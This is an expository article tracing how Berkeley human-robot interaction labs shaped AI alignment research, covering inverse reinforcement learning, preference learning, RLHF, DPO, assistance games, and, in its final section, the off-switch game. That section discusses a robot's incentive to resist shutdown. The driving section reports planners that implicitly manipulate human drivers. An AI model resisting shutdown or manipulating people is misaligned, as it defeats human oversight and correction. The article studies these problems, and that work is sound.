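# Human-robot interaction labs as a source of AI alignment researchers

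## Human-robot interaction, reward functions and the labs involved

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of robots that work with, around or for people, from factory arms that share a workbench with staff to self-driving cars. It draws on robotics, computer science, psychology and design. AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to do what people actually want. Both fields face the problem that a machine has to act on a person's wishes, which the person has never written down in full. From about 2015, a small group of roboticists, centred on the University of California, Berkeley, worked on this problem with robot arms and self-driving cars. Some of them later led safety work at frontier AI companies.

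A robot alone in a cage needs a motion plan that reaches the goal and avoids collisions. Anca Dragan, the roboticist around whom the group formed, called such motion "functional" in her doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), and argued that it is not enough once a person shares the task. When two people clear a dinner table and one reaches for the empty water bottle, the other sees where the hand is going and takes the plate beside it. If a robot does the reaching, its path may avoid collisions, but a person may still be unable to tell where the arm is going. Many standard planners search for paths partly at random. In *Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa ran one of them 20 times on the same reach, and the arm took a different route each time. To help, the robot's software also needs some estimate of the person's goal.

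### Reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

Roboticists commonly describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of acting step by step. An MDP has states (where the arm and the cups are), actions (how each joint can turn), transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action) and a reward function, which scores behaviour. An algorithm then looks for the policy, a rule for picking an action in each state, with the highest expected total reward. Motion planners often work with costs instead, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

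A reward function has to capture everything the designer cares about, which is difficult in a task like driving. Speed, comfort and distance from other cars can conflict, and few drivers could say how many seconds of delay a smoother stop is worth. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2004 paper from Stanford, Abbeel and Ng proposed learning the trade-off from an expert's driving.

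Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that does well under it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem for MDPs in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The problem has a difficulty they called degeneracy: many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since no action is then better than any other. As a rule of thumb, they preferred the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

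Methods that assume optimal behaviour handle real drivers badly, because drivers make mistakes and take odd turnings. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues gave every possible route a probability that rises exponentially with its reward, so a slightly worse route is slightly less likely and no route is impossible. They built the method for navigation and driving data, and it could also estimate a driver's destination from the first part of a journey. A descendant of the method was still the most popular form of IRL when Gleave and Toyer wrote *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

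### The Boltzmann-rational model

Any such method needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on what the person wants. The usual choice in this literature is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose better options exponentially more often:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of that choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose one option has reward 1 and the other has reward 2. At β = 1, the person picks the better one with probability e² ÷ (e¹ + e²), or about 73%. At β = 5, the probability is about 99%. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better one approaches 100%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so options with rewards 101 and 102 give the same probabilities.

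Bayes' rule lets a robot use the formula in reverse, to infer the reward from a person's choices. Suppose the robot's software starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the person values tea at 2 and coffee at 1, or the reverse. If the person picks tea, the probability that they prefer tea rises from 50% to 73% when β is 1, and to 99% when β is 5. If a designer sets β too high, the robot will therefore treat a single accidental choice as near-certain proof of what the person prefers.

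The Boltzmann model is older than robotics research on rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which still uses it, traces it to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. Economists know it as the multinomial logit, and for choices between two options it is the Bradley-Terry model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. Jeon, Milli and Dragan offered a justification for it in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). If a person settles for "good enough" and on average lands within some fixed margin of the best reward, the Boltzmann formula is the distribution that fits this description and assumes nothing further. A wider margin means a lower β.

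Jeon and colleagues also used the formula to interpret many kinds of human input within one scheme. The designer has to specify which options the person was choosing among and what robot behaviour each option stands for. When someone compares two recorded motions, the options are those two motions, but when someone demonstrates a motion, the options are all the motions that person could have shown. A demonstration can therefore rule out many more reward functions than a comparison can, but the designer has to guess the alternatives, and a bad guess can lead the robot to infer the wrong reward function. The scheme also covers pushing the robot's arm or pressing its off switch. Dragan herself has since called the model "completely wrong", though useful, in a talk posted as *Optimized Misalignment*.

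### Guessing an operator's goal

Dragan came to these questions through teleoperation, the control of a robot from a distance. In her doctoral work with her adviser, Siddhartha Srinivasa, a Microsoft Kinect sensor tracked the operator's body and a robot arm copied the movements. This sort of control is noisy and tiring, and some grasps are nearly impossible with it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, had the software predict which object the operator was reaching for and then blend the two sources of motion:

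robot's action = (1 − α) × operator's input + α × predicted action

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that it should depend on how confident the prediction is.

The prediction came from IRL. For each object on the table, the software calculates how much of a detour the operator has made if that object is the goal. The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest possible cost of finishing from here, minus the lowest possible cost from the start. The probability of each goal is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−detour). If the detour is 0.5 for a cup and 2.5 for a bottle, and both were equally likely beforehand, the cup has a probability of 88%. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with β = 1 and the detour as a negative reward. A crude cost, the sum of squared velocities along the path, worked well in practice. But Dragan and Srinivasa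 noticed that some operators went straight for the object and others moved along one dimension at a time, so a good predictor would have to adapt to its user.

Eight students tested the system, each reaching for one of two objects with two kinds of help. "Timid" help never took over fully, while "aggressive" help took charge once its confidence passed a threshold. Wrong predictions added about 30 seconds to a task, and timid help did significantly better in those cases. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, every user finished faster with aggressive help. Dragan calculated that aggressive help saves time overall only if the prediction is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases, though the figure is rough because only eight people took part. Some users preferred timid help on easy tasks, although it was slightly slower, because they felt in control. Others did not realise that the arm had stopped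 following their movements and that they were now following its. One said that help is good as long as you can tell that the robot is doing the right thing, a complaint as much about how the robot moves as about how well it predicts.

### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) studies how a robot's planner can make the robot's goal easy for a person to infer. Legible motion lets a watcher who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Predictable motion is what a watcher who already knows the goal would expect to see.

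Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, while legible motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly. People tend to assume that these are the same, and they nearly are when there is only one object on the table, but they differ when two bottles stand side by side. The predictable reach for the right-hand bottle is a straight line, but for much of the way the hand could be heading for either bottle. Swinging the hand out to the right reveals the goal almost at once, though an observer who knew the goal would not expect that motion. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare predictable motion to the scrawl in a diary, which is what the writer's friends would expect, and legible motion to the neat writing on a note meant for someone else to read.

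To plan a legible path, the software assumes that the watcher infers the goal from detours, as the teleoperation system did. It scores a path by the probability the watcher would assign to the true goal, averaged over the whole movement with more weight on the early part. It starts from the predictable path and gradually bends it to raise the score. This produces exaggeration, one of the Disney animators' basic principles, though nobody had programmed it in.

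With two possible goals, the legibility score can keep rising as the robot's path swings wider, but a real person would eventually decide that the robot had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the path's cost, which limited how surprising it could be. When they tested different caps online with about 300 people, legibility rose up to a middle setting and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, the widest swing left viewers less confident about the goal and more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither object.

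An earlier online experiment with 432 people compared legible and predictable motion, using a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot named HERB and a filmed human. Viewers stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. Legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, a significant but small effect. Viewers found the predictable paths closer to what they expected for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The planner used a single cost function to model what people expect, but when Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, they got five different answers. One person thought HERB's hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

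Legible motion also helped in a physical task when the robot's target was unclear. In Dragan's thesis, 18 people filled tea orders with HERB. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people took 33% less time to identify the right one with legible motion than with predictable motion, but there was no difference when the cups were well apart. The gain in total task time was not significant, partly because some people looked back at the robot to check their guess. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible version. Functional motion came last by a wide margin, but Dragan had deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths, so the gap is probably larger than an ordinary planner would produce.

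### AlphaGo and the choice of objective

In all this work, nobody doubted that the robot should pick up the right object and hit nothing. Dragan recalls in *Optimized Misalignment* that the trouble was that robots failed to pick things up and did hit them. In *AI agents that do what we want*, a report on one of Dragan's 2023 lectures, Jackie Brown likewise describes Dragan as saying that roboticists paid little attention to defining objectives when she was a graduate student.

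Dragan dates her change of mind to her first years on the Berkeley faculty, when she and her colleagues watched AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) calls it "a little bit of a holy crap moment". Machines were getting much better at optimising whatever objective they had. The objective in Go is easy to specify because the rules determine who wins. Dragan found no such rule for driving during the six years she spent a day a week at the self-driving company Waymo. A car should not normally cross a double line, for example, but sometimes any sensible driver would. Her field had formulated its problems as though the reward function "falls from the sky", and she came to think that specifying it would be harder than optimising it.

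She recalled this years later, and her dates are a little loose. She places the scene in 2015, but the match took place in March 2016. She also says that she began working on alignment in 2015, soon after *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, so AlphaGo probably strengthened a worry she already had. She was already making the argument in January 2017, ten months after the match, when she told Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, in *Anca Dragan Interview*, that AI researchers had always assumed a known utility function and that people, including AI experts, are bad at specifying one. She proposed then that a machine should stay uncertain about its objective and treat what people do and say as evidence about it. Her earlier robotics papers had raised a related problem. In 2014 she and Srinivasa listed finding the right cost function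 as the first open challenge for legible motion, though they meant the cost that an observer expects the robot to minimise, not what the person wants done.

### The labs

Dragan joined Berkeley in 2015 and set up the InterACT Lab (Interactive Autonomy and Collaborative Technologies). An early biography from CIPPRS, a Canadian society for computer vision research, already lists value alignment among the lab's themes, along with driving and manipulation. A later CITRIS profile adds language models and recommendation systems. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the 2000 paper on IRL, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, with Dragan as a co-principal investigator. Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked with Russell and Dragan as a doctoral student and now leads a group at MIT. Andreea Bobu, also at MIT, took her doctorate with Dragan and, according to her home page, studies how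 people and robots can reach a shared representation of a task. Andrea Bajcsy, who has a group at Carnegie Mellon, was also Dragan's doctoral student. Jaime Fernández Fisac worked with Dragan at Berkeley before starting his group at Princeton. Dorsa Sadigh, now at Stanford, had other formal advisers at Berkeley, Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry, but Dragan says she herself moved into alignment through students including Sadigh. She also credits Sadigh with learning rewards from people's comparisons before that became the standard way to train chatbots.

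## Robot cars that influence drivers and learn from their choices

Dorsa Sadigh's doctoral work at Berkeley applied inverse reinforcement learning to driving. In 2016 she and her colleagues built a planner for an autonomous car that predicts how a nearby driver will react to the car's movements. In 2017 they estimated what people want from a car by showing them pairs of trajectories and asking which they preferred. The 2017 method is closely related to the one OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT.

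### Planning around a driver's reaction

Planners for autonomous cars usually treated other cars as moving obstacles, predicting where each one was going and keeping out of its way. This is safe but overly cautious. A car that needs to change lanes in dense traffic may wait a long time for a gap, while a human driver edges over and the car behind makes room. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave the planner a model of how the other driver would respond to the robot car's actions.

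One could describe the situation as a game between two players who do not know each other's reward functions. In her thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh gives two reasons for not solving that game. The computation is prohibitive, and people do not work out game-theoretic equilibria in everyday tasks anyway. She assumed something simpler: over the next few moments the driver can tell where the autonomous car is going, and picks the best reply. If u stands for the car's planned actions and h for the driver's, the problem has two parts:

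driver's reply to u = the h that maximises R_driver(u, h)

car's plan = the u that maximises R_car(u, driver's reply to u)

This is a nested optimisation because the software has to solve the driver's problem every time it scores a plan for the car. Sadigh estimated R_driver beforehand, using IRL on one person's driving in a simulator. R_driver is a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edge of the road, position in the lane, speed, heading and closeness to the other car.

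To improve a plan, the software needs to know how the driver's reply shifts when the plan shifts slightly. Sadigh calculated this by implicit differentiation. At the driver's best reply, the slope of R_driver with respect to h is zero. It must still be zero at the new best reply after the car's plan changes, which gives:

change in reply per unit change in plan = −(∂²R_driver/∂h²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_driver/∂h∂u

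Suppose a driver wants to travel at 30 metres per second but also to match the speed u of the car in front, with R_driver = −(h − 30)² − (h − u)², where h is the driver's speed. The two second derivatives are −4 and 2, so the formula gives ½. If the car in front slows by 2 metres per second, the driver slows by 1. The planner uses this number to work out whether slowing down is worthwhile, given how the driver will respond. It plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again.

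Sadigh and her colleagues added a term to the car's reward for affecting the other driver in a particular way. When they rewarded the car for slowing the other driver down, it merged in front of that driver, who would then have to brake. When they rewarded it for getting the driver to move left or right, it blocked two lanes so that the driver would move into the third. At an intersection, they rewarded it for getting the other driver to go first, and it backed up slightly. The software had no hand-written rules for signalling to other drivers. The car also merged in front of the other driver when its only aim was to reach its destination quickly.

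Ten people with driving licences then took the other driver's place, using a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. In the control condition, the car was rewarded only for ordinary driving, such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. When the reward included the extra term, people drove more slowly (F(1,160) = 228.54) and more often moved to the intended side (F(2,227) = 55.58) and went first at the intersection (χ²(1,129) = 106.41), all with p < 0.0001. Because the same ten people drove repeatedly, the results are good evidence that the manoeuvres worked on this group but weaker evidence about drivers in general. The speed and lane effects were smaller than the planner predicted because people did not react exactly like its model of them.

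### Testing whether a driver is paying attention

The 2016 planner used one reward function for every driver. An aggressive driver, or one looking at a phone, might not brake when a car merges in front. Sadigh's next planner therefore kept a probability for each of two driver models, attentive and distracted. The distracted model used the learned reward function with less weight on avoiding collisions.

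The software updated these probabilities with Bayes' rule as it observed the driver. It also gave the car extra reward for actions likely to reduce its uncertainty, measured by entropy. This led the car to nudge into the next lane or brake slightly, because the two models predict different reactions. At intersections, it inched forward to find out whether it could go. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes both this manoeuvre and reversing to make the other driver go first.

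Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried this version, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a mobile phone. The probing car identified whether they were attentive more accurately than a car that only watched. Across both kinds of car, the average probability assigned to "attentive" was 66% for attentive drivers and 34% for distracted ones. The car's reward function was inadequate in these experiments. Sadigh reports that the car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle, collided with it or left the road. She had manually chosen the features and the trade-off between probing and driving, and this is the kind of specification problem that worried Dragan.

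The planner also depends on the driver model being roughly right. Sadigh worked out what a driver might do if the learned reward of any sequence of actions could be wrong by up to δ. The model could overestimate the reward of the predicted best response by δ and underestimate that of another by δ, so the driver might choose any response whose learned reward is within 2δ of the best. Software can search these responses for the one that is worst for the car, and in a driving example Sadigh found responses that led to unsafe outcomes.

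Other researchers in the group soon saw that the planner could behave badly even when it was right about the driver. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), Dragan and her co-authors observed that cars planned with game theory were "starting to become more aggressive". They added a courtesy term to the car's objective, a penalty for making things worse for the other driver. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), Sadigh and her co-authors acknowledged that a car optimising its own reward can implicitly "manipulate" a human driver. They wanted to use that influence to improve traffic flow, but the same mathematics works for any objective a designer chooses.

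### Choosing between two trajectories

The driving planner learned its reward function from demonstrations, which are a poor guide to what a passenger wants because people may want a car to drive differently than they do. Demonstrating a task on a robot arm is harder than demonstrating driving, because few people can coordinate seven joints at once. Asking people for a score does not help much either, since it is hard to say whether a lane change deserves a 6 or a 7.

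In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues instead asked people to choose between two short trajectories for their own car. The software keeps the cars' starting positions and the other car's actions the same in both.

The reward of a trajectory is w·Φ, where Φ lists the five driving features added up over the trajectory and w gives each feature's weight. Let φ be the features of A minus those of B. The probability that a person with weights w picks A is then

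P(A | w) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−w·φ))

This is the Boltzmann model for two options, with β set to 1. The software begins with a uniform distribution over all weight vectors of length 1 or less. After each answer it applies Bayes' rule to every w:

new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × P(answer | w)

Suppose A scores 2 higher than B on speed and 2 lower on keeping clear of the other car. Someone with weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on clearance would pick A with 77% probability, since w·φ is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. Someone more cautious, with the weights swapped, would pick A with 23% probability. If the person picks B, the odds of the cautious weights over the fast ones rise by a factor of about 3.3.

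### Picking the next question

A yes-or-no comparison carries at most one bit of information, so it matters which pair the software shows. Sadigh's method scores each possible question by how much of the distribution over w the answer would eliminate. She calls this the volume removed. Since the software does not know the answer in advance, it uses the worse case:

score of a question = the smaller of (1 − P(A)) and (1 − P(B))

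Here P(A) is the predicted probability of A, averaged over all the remaining weights. If P(A) is 90%, the answer A would remove only 10% of the volume, so the question scores 0.1. A question with even odds scores 0.5, the highest possible. The method therefore favours pairs for which the remaining weights predict different answers.

If A and B are identical, every hypothesis predicts even odds, so this rule, taken literally, gives the top score to a question that provides no information. Sadigh's software avoided this because it used a simplified update, which multiplies the probability of w by 1 if w agrees with the answer and by a smaller number if it does not. With identical trajectories, no probability shrinks, so the score is zero. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), partly to deal with this problem. Information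 gain also gives higher scores to questions that the person can answer with confidence.

Most earlier methods picked the next question from a ready-made list. Sadigh's software constructed new questions by adjusting the starting positions and controls of both cars until the score stopped rising. It estimated the score from random samples of w, because computing exact volumes would take too long. Sadigh also proved that picking the best question one at a time removes at least 95% of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, if it asks about three times as many questions. The proof ignores errors from the sampling and from the search for questions, so the software may fall short of this guarantee.

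The main test used a simulated person with known weights. Sadigh ran the method for 200 questions and measured the angle between the true weights and the software's estimate. The method came significantly closer to the true weights than a version that did not choose questions by how informative they were, and it also did better than one that searched a fixed set of questions. The advantage over the fixed set disappeared when the questions did not have to use trajectories a car could drive. Building questions from scratch helped because real cars limit which comparisons are possible.

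In a later usability study, each person answered ten questions, with the learning starting from a common reference distribution instead of the uniform one. They then rated three kinds of driving on a seven-point scale: one based on the learned weights, one on slightly altered weights and one on very different weights. People tended to prefer the driving based on the learned weights. But most of them ended up with nearly the same weights, so the study does not show that the method can tailor a car to its passenger. Sadigh attributed the similarity to the simple features and simulator. The shared starting point may also have contributed, because ten answers can shift a distribution only by a limited amount.

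### Was this RLHF "before it was cool"?

Dragan has described Sadigh's work as "RLHF before it was cool". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements. Language-model researchers usually trace it to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. That paper came out in June 2017 and Sadigh's appeared at a robotics conference that July, so the two groups were working at the same time.

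| | Sadigh and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Weighted sum of five features | Neural network |
| What people compared | Trajectories constructed for the question | Clips of the agent's behaviour, one or two seconds long |
| Choice of questions | Largest volume removed | Most disagreement among several reward networks |
| Number of comparisons | 10 per person, 200 in simulation | About 700 for simulated robots, 5,500 for Atari games |
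| Use of the learned reward | Planning with a known model of the car | Deep reinforcement learning |

Both groups applied the Boltzmann model to the total reward of each trajectory or clip. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Their biggest departure was using a neural network, which meant that a designer didn't have to list the relevant features. The method could therefore be used for behaviour that nobody knows how to describe in five numbers, such as a backflip, which they taught to a simulated one-legged robot with about 900 comparisons. Choosing questions carefully was less important to them, and their rule for doing so sometimes led to worse performance than choosing at random.

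Sadigh's software learned a reward from human feedback, and a planner with a built-in model of how cars move optimised that reward. Strictly speaking, this was not reinforcement learning. Christiano's agents found good behaviour by trial and error while the reward was still changing, which is closer to how companies later trained chatbots.

Learning from comparisons predates both groups' work. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli published *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, whose method asked people to compare pairs of trajectories, chose the pairs actively and used Bayes' rule. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag proposed another active method, APRIL, the same year, and Christiano and colleagues said their own algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's work. Dragan had also worked in this area before Sadigh's paper. She co-wrote *Active Comparison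 Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, which appeared at a robotics workshop in 2016.

Biyik and Sadigh's *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), the first paper on the subject from Sadigh's own group, cites both APRIL and Christiano's paper, so the robotics researchers knew of the OpenAI and DeepMind work by then. The two 2017 papers came out too close together for either to have built on the other's published version, and the older work and the standard choice model easily explain their similarities.

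Dragan's remark is therefore fair if "cool" means language models. Christiano and others at OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous in late 2022. The remark is wrong as a claim about who came first. The work that led from the 2017 papers to ChatGPT also took place at OpenAI, involved several of the same authors, and did not depend on Sadigh's paper.

### Preference learning at Stanford

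After Sadigh moved to Stanford, her group worked on the practical limits of the 2017 method, which made people wait while it constructed each question. Biyik and Sadigh's 2018 method generated several questions at once. Because the highest-scoring questions may be nearly identical, the method has to make the batch varied as well as informative. In an overview from Stanford's ILIAD lab (2018), the group justified the use of comparisons by citing psychologists' findings that people answer them fairly reliably when there are only a few options. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik and Sadigh (2024) addressed the problem of similar questions with determinantal point processes, a family of probability distributions that favours sets whose members differ.

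Comparisons are also a slow way to learn a complicated reward. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations, which can be useful even when clumsy, to get a rough estimate and then refined it with comparisons. They tested this on a real robot arm with 15 people. Kochenderfer, Sadigh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, dropped the assumption that reward is a weighted sum of features. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit curved relationships and estimates its own uncertainty, so the software could still choose its questions.

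All of these methods learn a reward function and then optimise it. RLHF for language models did the same, but optimising the reward took a lot of computation and was often unstable. In 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), by Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford, showed how to skip the second stage. The three lead authors were doctoral students connected with Chelsea Finn's robot-learning lab, and Finn was a co-author. The other two authors were Stefano Ermon, who works on machine learning, and Christopher Manning, who works on language, so the paper came only partly from robotics.

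In standard RLHF, the model is supposed to earn a high reward without drifting too far from a reference model, usually the version that existed before this stage of training. Let λ be the strength of the penalty for drifting. (The DPO paper calls it β, but it is not the β that measures a person's reliability.) The best policy π for a given reward r has a known form:

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r(answer) ÷ λ)

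Rafailov and colleagues turned this around and wrote the reward in terms of the policy. It equals λ log(π ÷ π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels in the Boltzmann formula. The result is a formula for human preferences that contains no separate reward model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ log[π(A) ÷ π_ref(A)] − λ log[π(B) ÷ π_ref(B)])

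Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)), the function that Sadigh used to update her driving weights. Training adjusts π to maximize the probability of the choices in the data. Suppose λ is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved the probability of answer B. The ratio of A's probability to B's has grown fourfold, so the formula gives odds of 4^0.5, or 2 to 1, that a person prefers A.

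In summarising Reddit posts, DPO beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 57% for the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. Its larger attraction was simplicity, since it needs no reward model and no trial and error during training. Meta used it in training Llama 3. But DPO in its original form learns from a fixed collection of comparisons, so it doesn't include the main contribution of Sadigh's 2017 driving paper, which was a way to choose what to ask next.

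Sadigh and Finn co-wrote the follow-up, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), with Sadigh's student Joey Hejna as first author. The paper extended the idea from single answers to sequences of actions, which a robot needs. It also changed the assumption about what people are judging. Suppose a robot arm gets reward for being near a cup. In one clip, the arm starts beside the cup and moves away. In another, it starts far away and heads straight for the cup. The first clip may have the higher total reward, but many people would prefer the second because the arm is doing the right thing.

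Hejna and colleagues therefore assumed that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose actions come closer to the best available. Under a standard assumption about the optimal policy, an action's advantage over the alternatives is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it. Researchers can then train the policy directly on comparisons by raising the probability of the actions in preferred clips relative to those in rejected ones. DPO is a special case with a single step and a reference model. Hejna and colleagues tested the method on simulated manipulation tasks, where it generally matched or beat methods that needed reinforcement learning. In the main experiments, though, software generated the preferences by calculating regret, so the results are evidence that the algorithm works when people judge by regret, but they don't show whether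 people actually judge that way.

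## Assistance games and the off-switch problem

Most of the methods in the last section learn a reward function first and then optimise it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, proposed merging the two stages. It modelled the person and the robot as two players in a game who share one reward, which only the person knows. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. Abbeel had also co-written the 2004 paper on apprenticeship learning.

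They saw two flaws in simply applying IRL to a person. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts that person's reward function will want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the person's reward instead. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person is doing the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching. A person who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot where the spare beans are or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. Someone trying to teach the robot would show it both, and the robot could help by asking questions.

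### Two players and one reward

An assistance game extends the MDP to two players, so the transition probabilities and the reward depend on what both of them do. The reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), also depends on a set of reward parameters, written θ. Here s is the state and a_H and a_R are the two actions. At the start, chance picks a state and a value of θ from a distribution that both players know. The human sees θ and the robot does not. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises

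expected sum over time of γᵗ × R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this formula rewards teaching or asking questions. They pay off anyway, because a robot that knows θ earns more for both players.

Planning for two players with different private information is very hard in general, and algorithms for it can take doubly exponential time. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "if you prefer tea, fill the kettle; if you prefer coffee, open the cupboard". The human applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator uses Bayes' rule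 to update its probabilities for θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the state. If the game has 100 states and 10 values of θ, the POMDP has 1,000 states.

The coordinator and the robot have observed the same things, so they assign the same probabilities to θ. The robot therefore needs only the current state and those probabilities, not the rest of the history.

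The drawback is that five human actions and ten values of θ give 5¹⁰ possible rules, or almost 10 million, at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also works for some humans who are not perfectly rational. Neither paper solves the coordination problem. An optimal pair of policies is the best the two players could do if they had agreed on a strategy beforehand, but a designer can program only the robot, not the human.

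### Why a good teacher gives up some reward

In one of the 2016 paper's examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then infer that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is close to 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the items they make but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

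The same sums give the exact range of θ in which making one of each is best. Two staples give a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), and one of each gives 1 + 50 = 51. One of each is therefore better once θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45, and by symmetry it stops being better above 51/92, or about 0.55. A person who demonstrated only the best immediate behaviour would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5. This is like Dragan's legible motion with the roles reversed, because the human accepts a slightly worse action so that the robot can infer the goal.

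Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated grid with areas of high and low reward. A simulated human drove the robot for the first half of the game, and then the robot started from a random square and drove itself, using maximum entropy IRL to estimate the reward. The "expert" human collected as much reward as possible. The "instructive" human also tried to make the demonstration resemble what the robot would expect to see, on average, from someone with the true θ. In one example with two good areas, the instructive human visited both, while the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other.

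They tested both humans on 500 random sets of reward parameters, with either 3 or 10 features. The robot lost significantly less reward after instructive demonstrations, and its estimate of the reward function was also better on two other measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 throughout). The instructive human did best when the robot assumed the human was moderately reliable. If the robot expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfect behaviour, many different rewards led to the same predicted path. Software played the human in every run, so the experiment suggests how people should teach this kind of robot but doesn't show that they teach this way.

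### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, whatever the goal is. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Other researchers had tried to remove this reason by adjusting the robot's reward to make it indifferent to being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether making the robot uncertain about its goal would work better. The paper offers a way to get a robot to let people correct it or shut it down, which alignment researchers call corrigibility, without programming in that behaviour directly.

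The robot in the game has three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, in which case the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Let U be the action's value to the human, who knows it. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, and E stands for the average over that distribution:

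value of acting = E[U]

value of switching off = 0

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

The last line holds because a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

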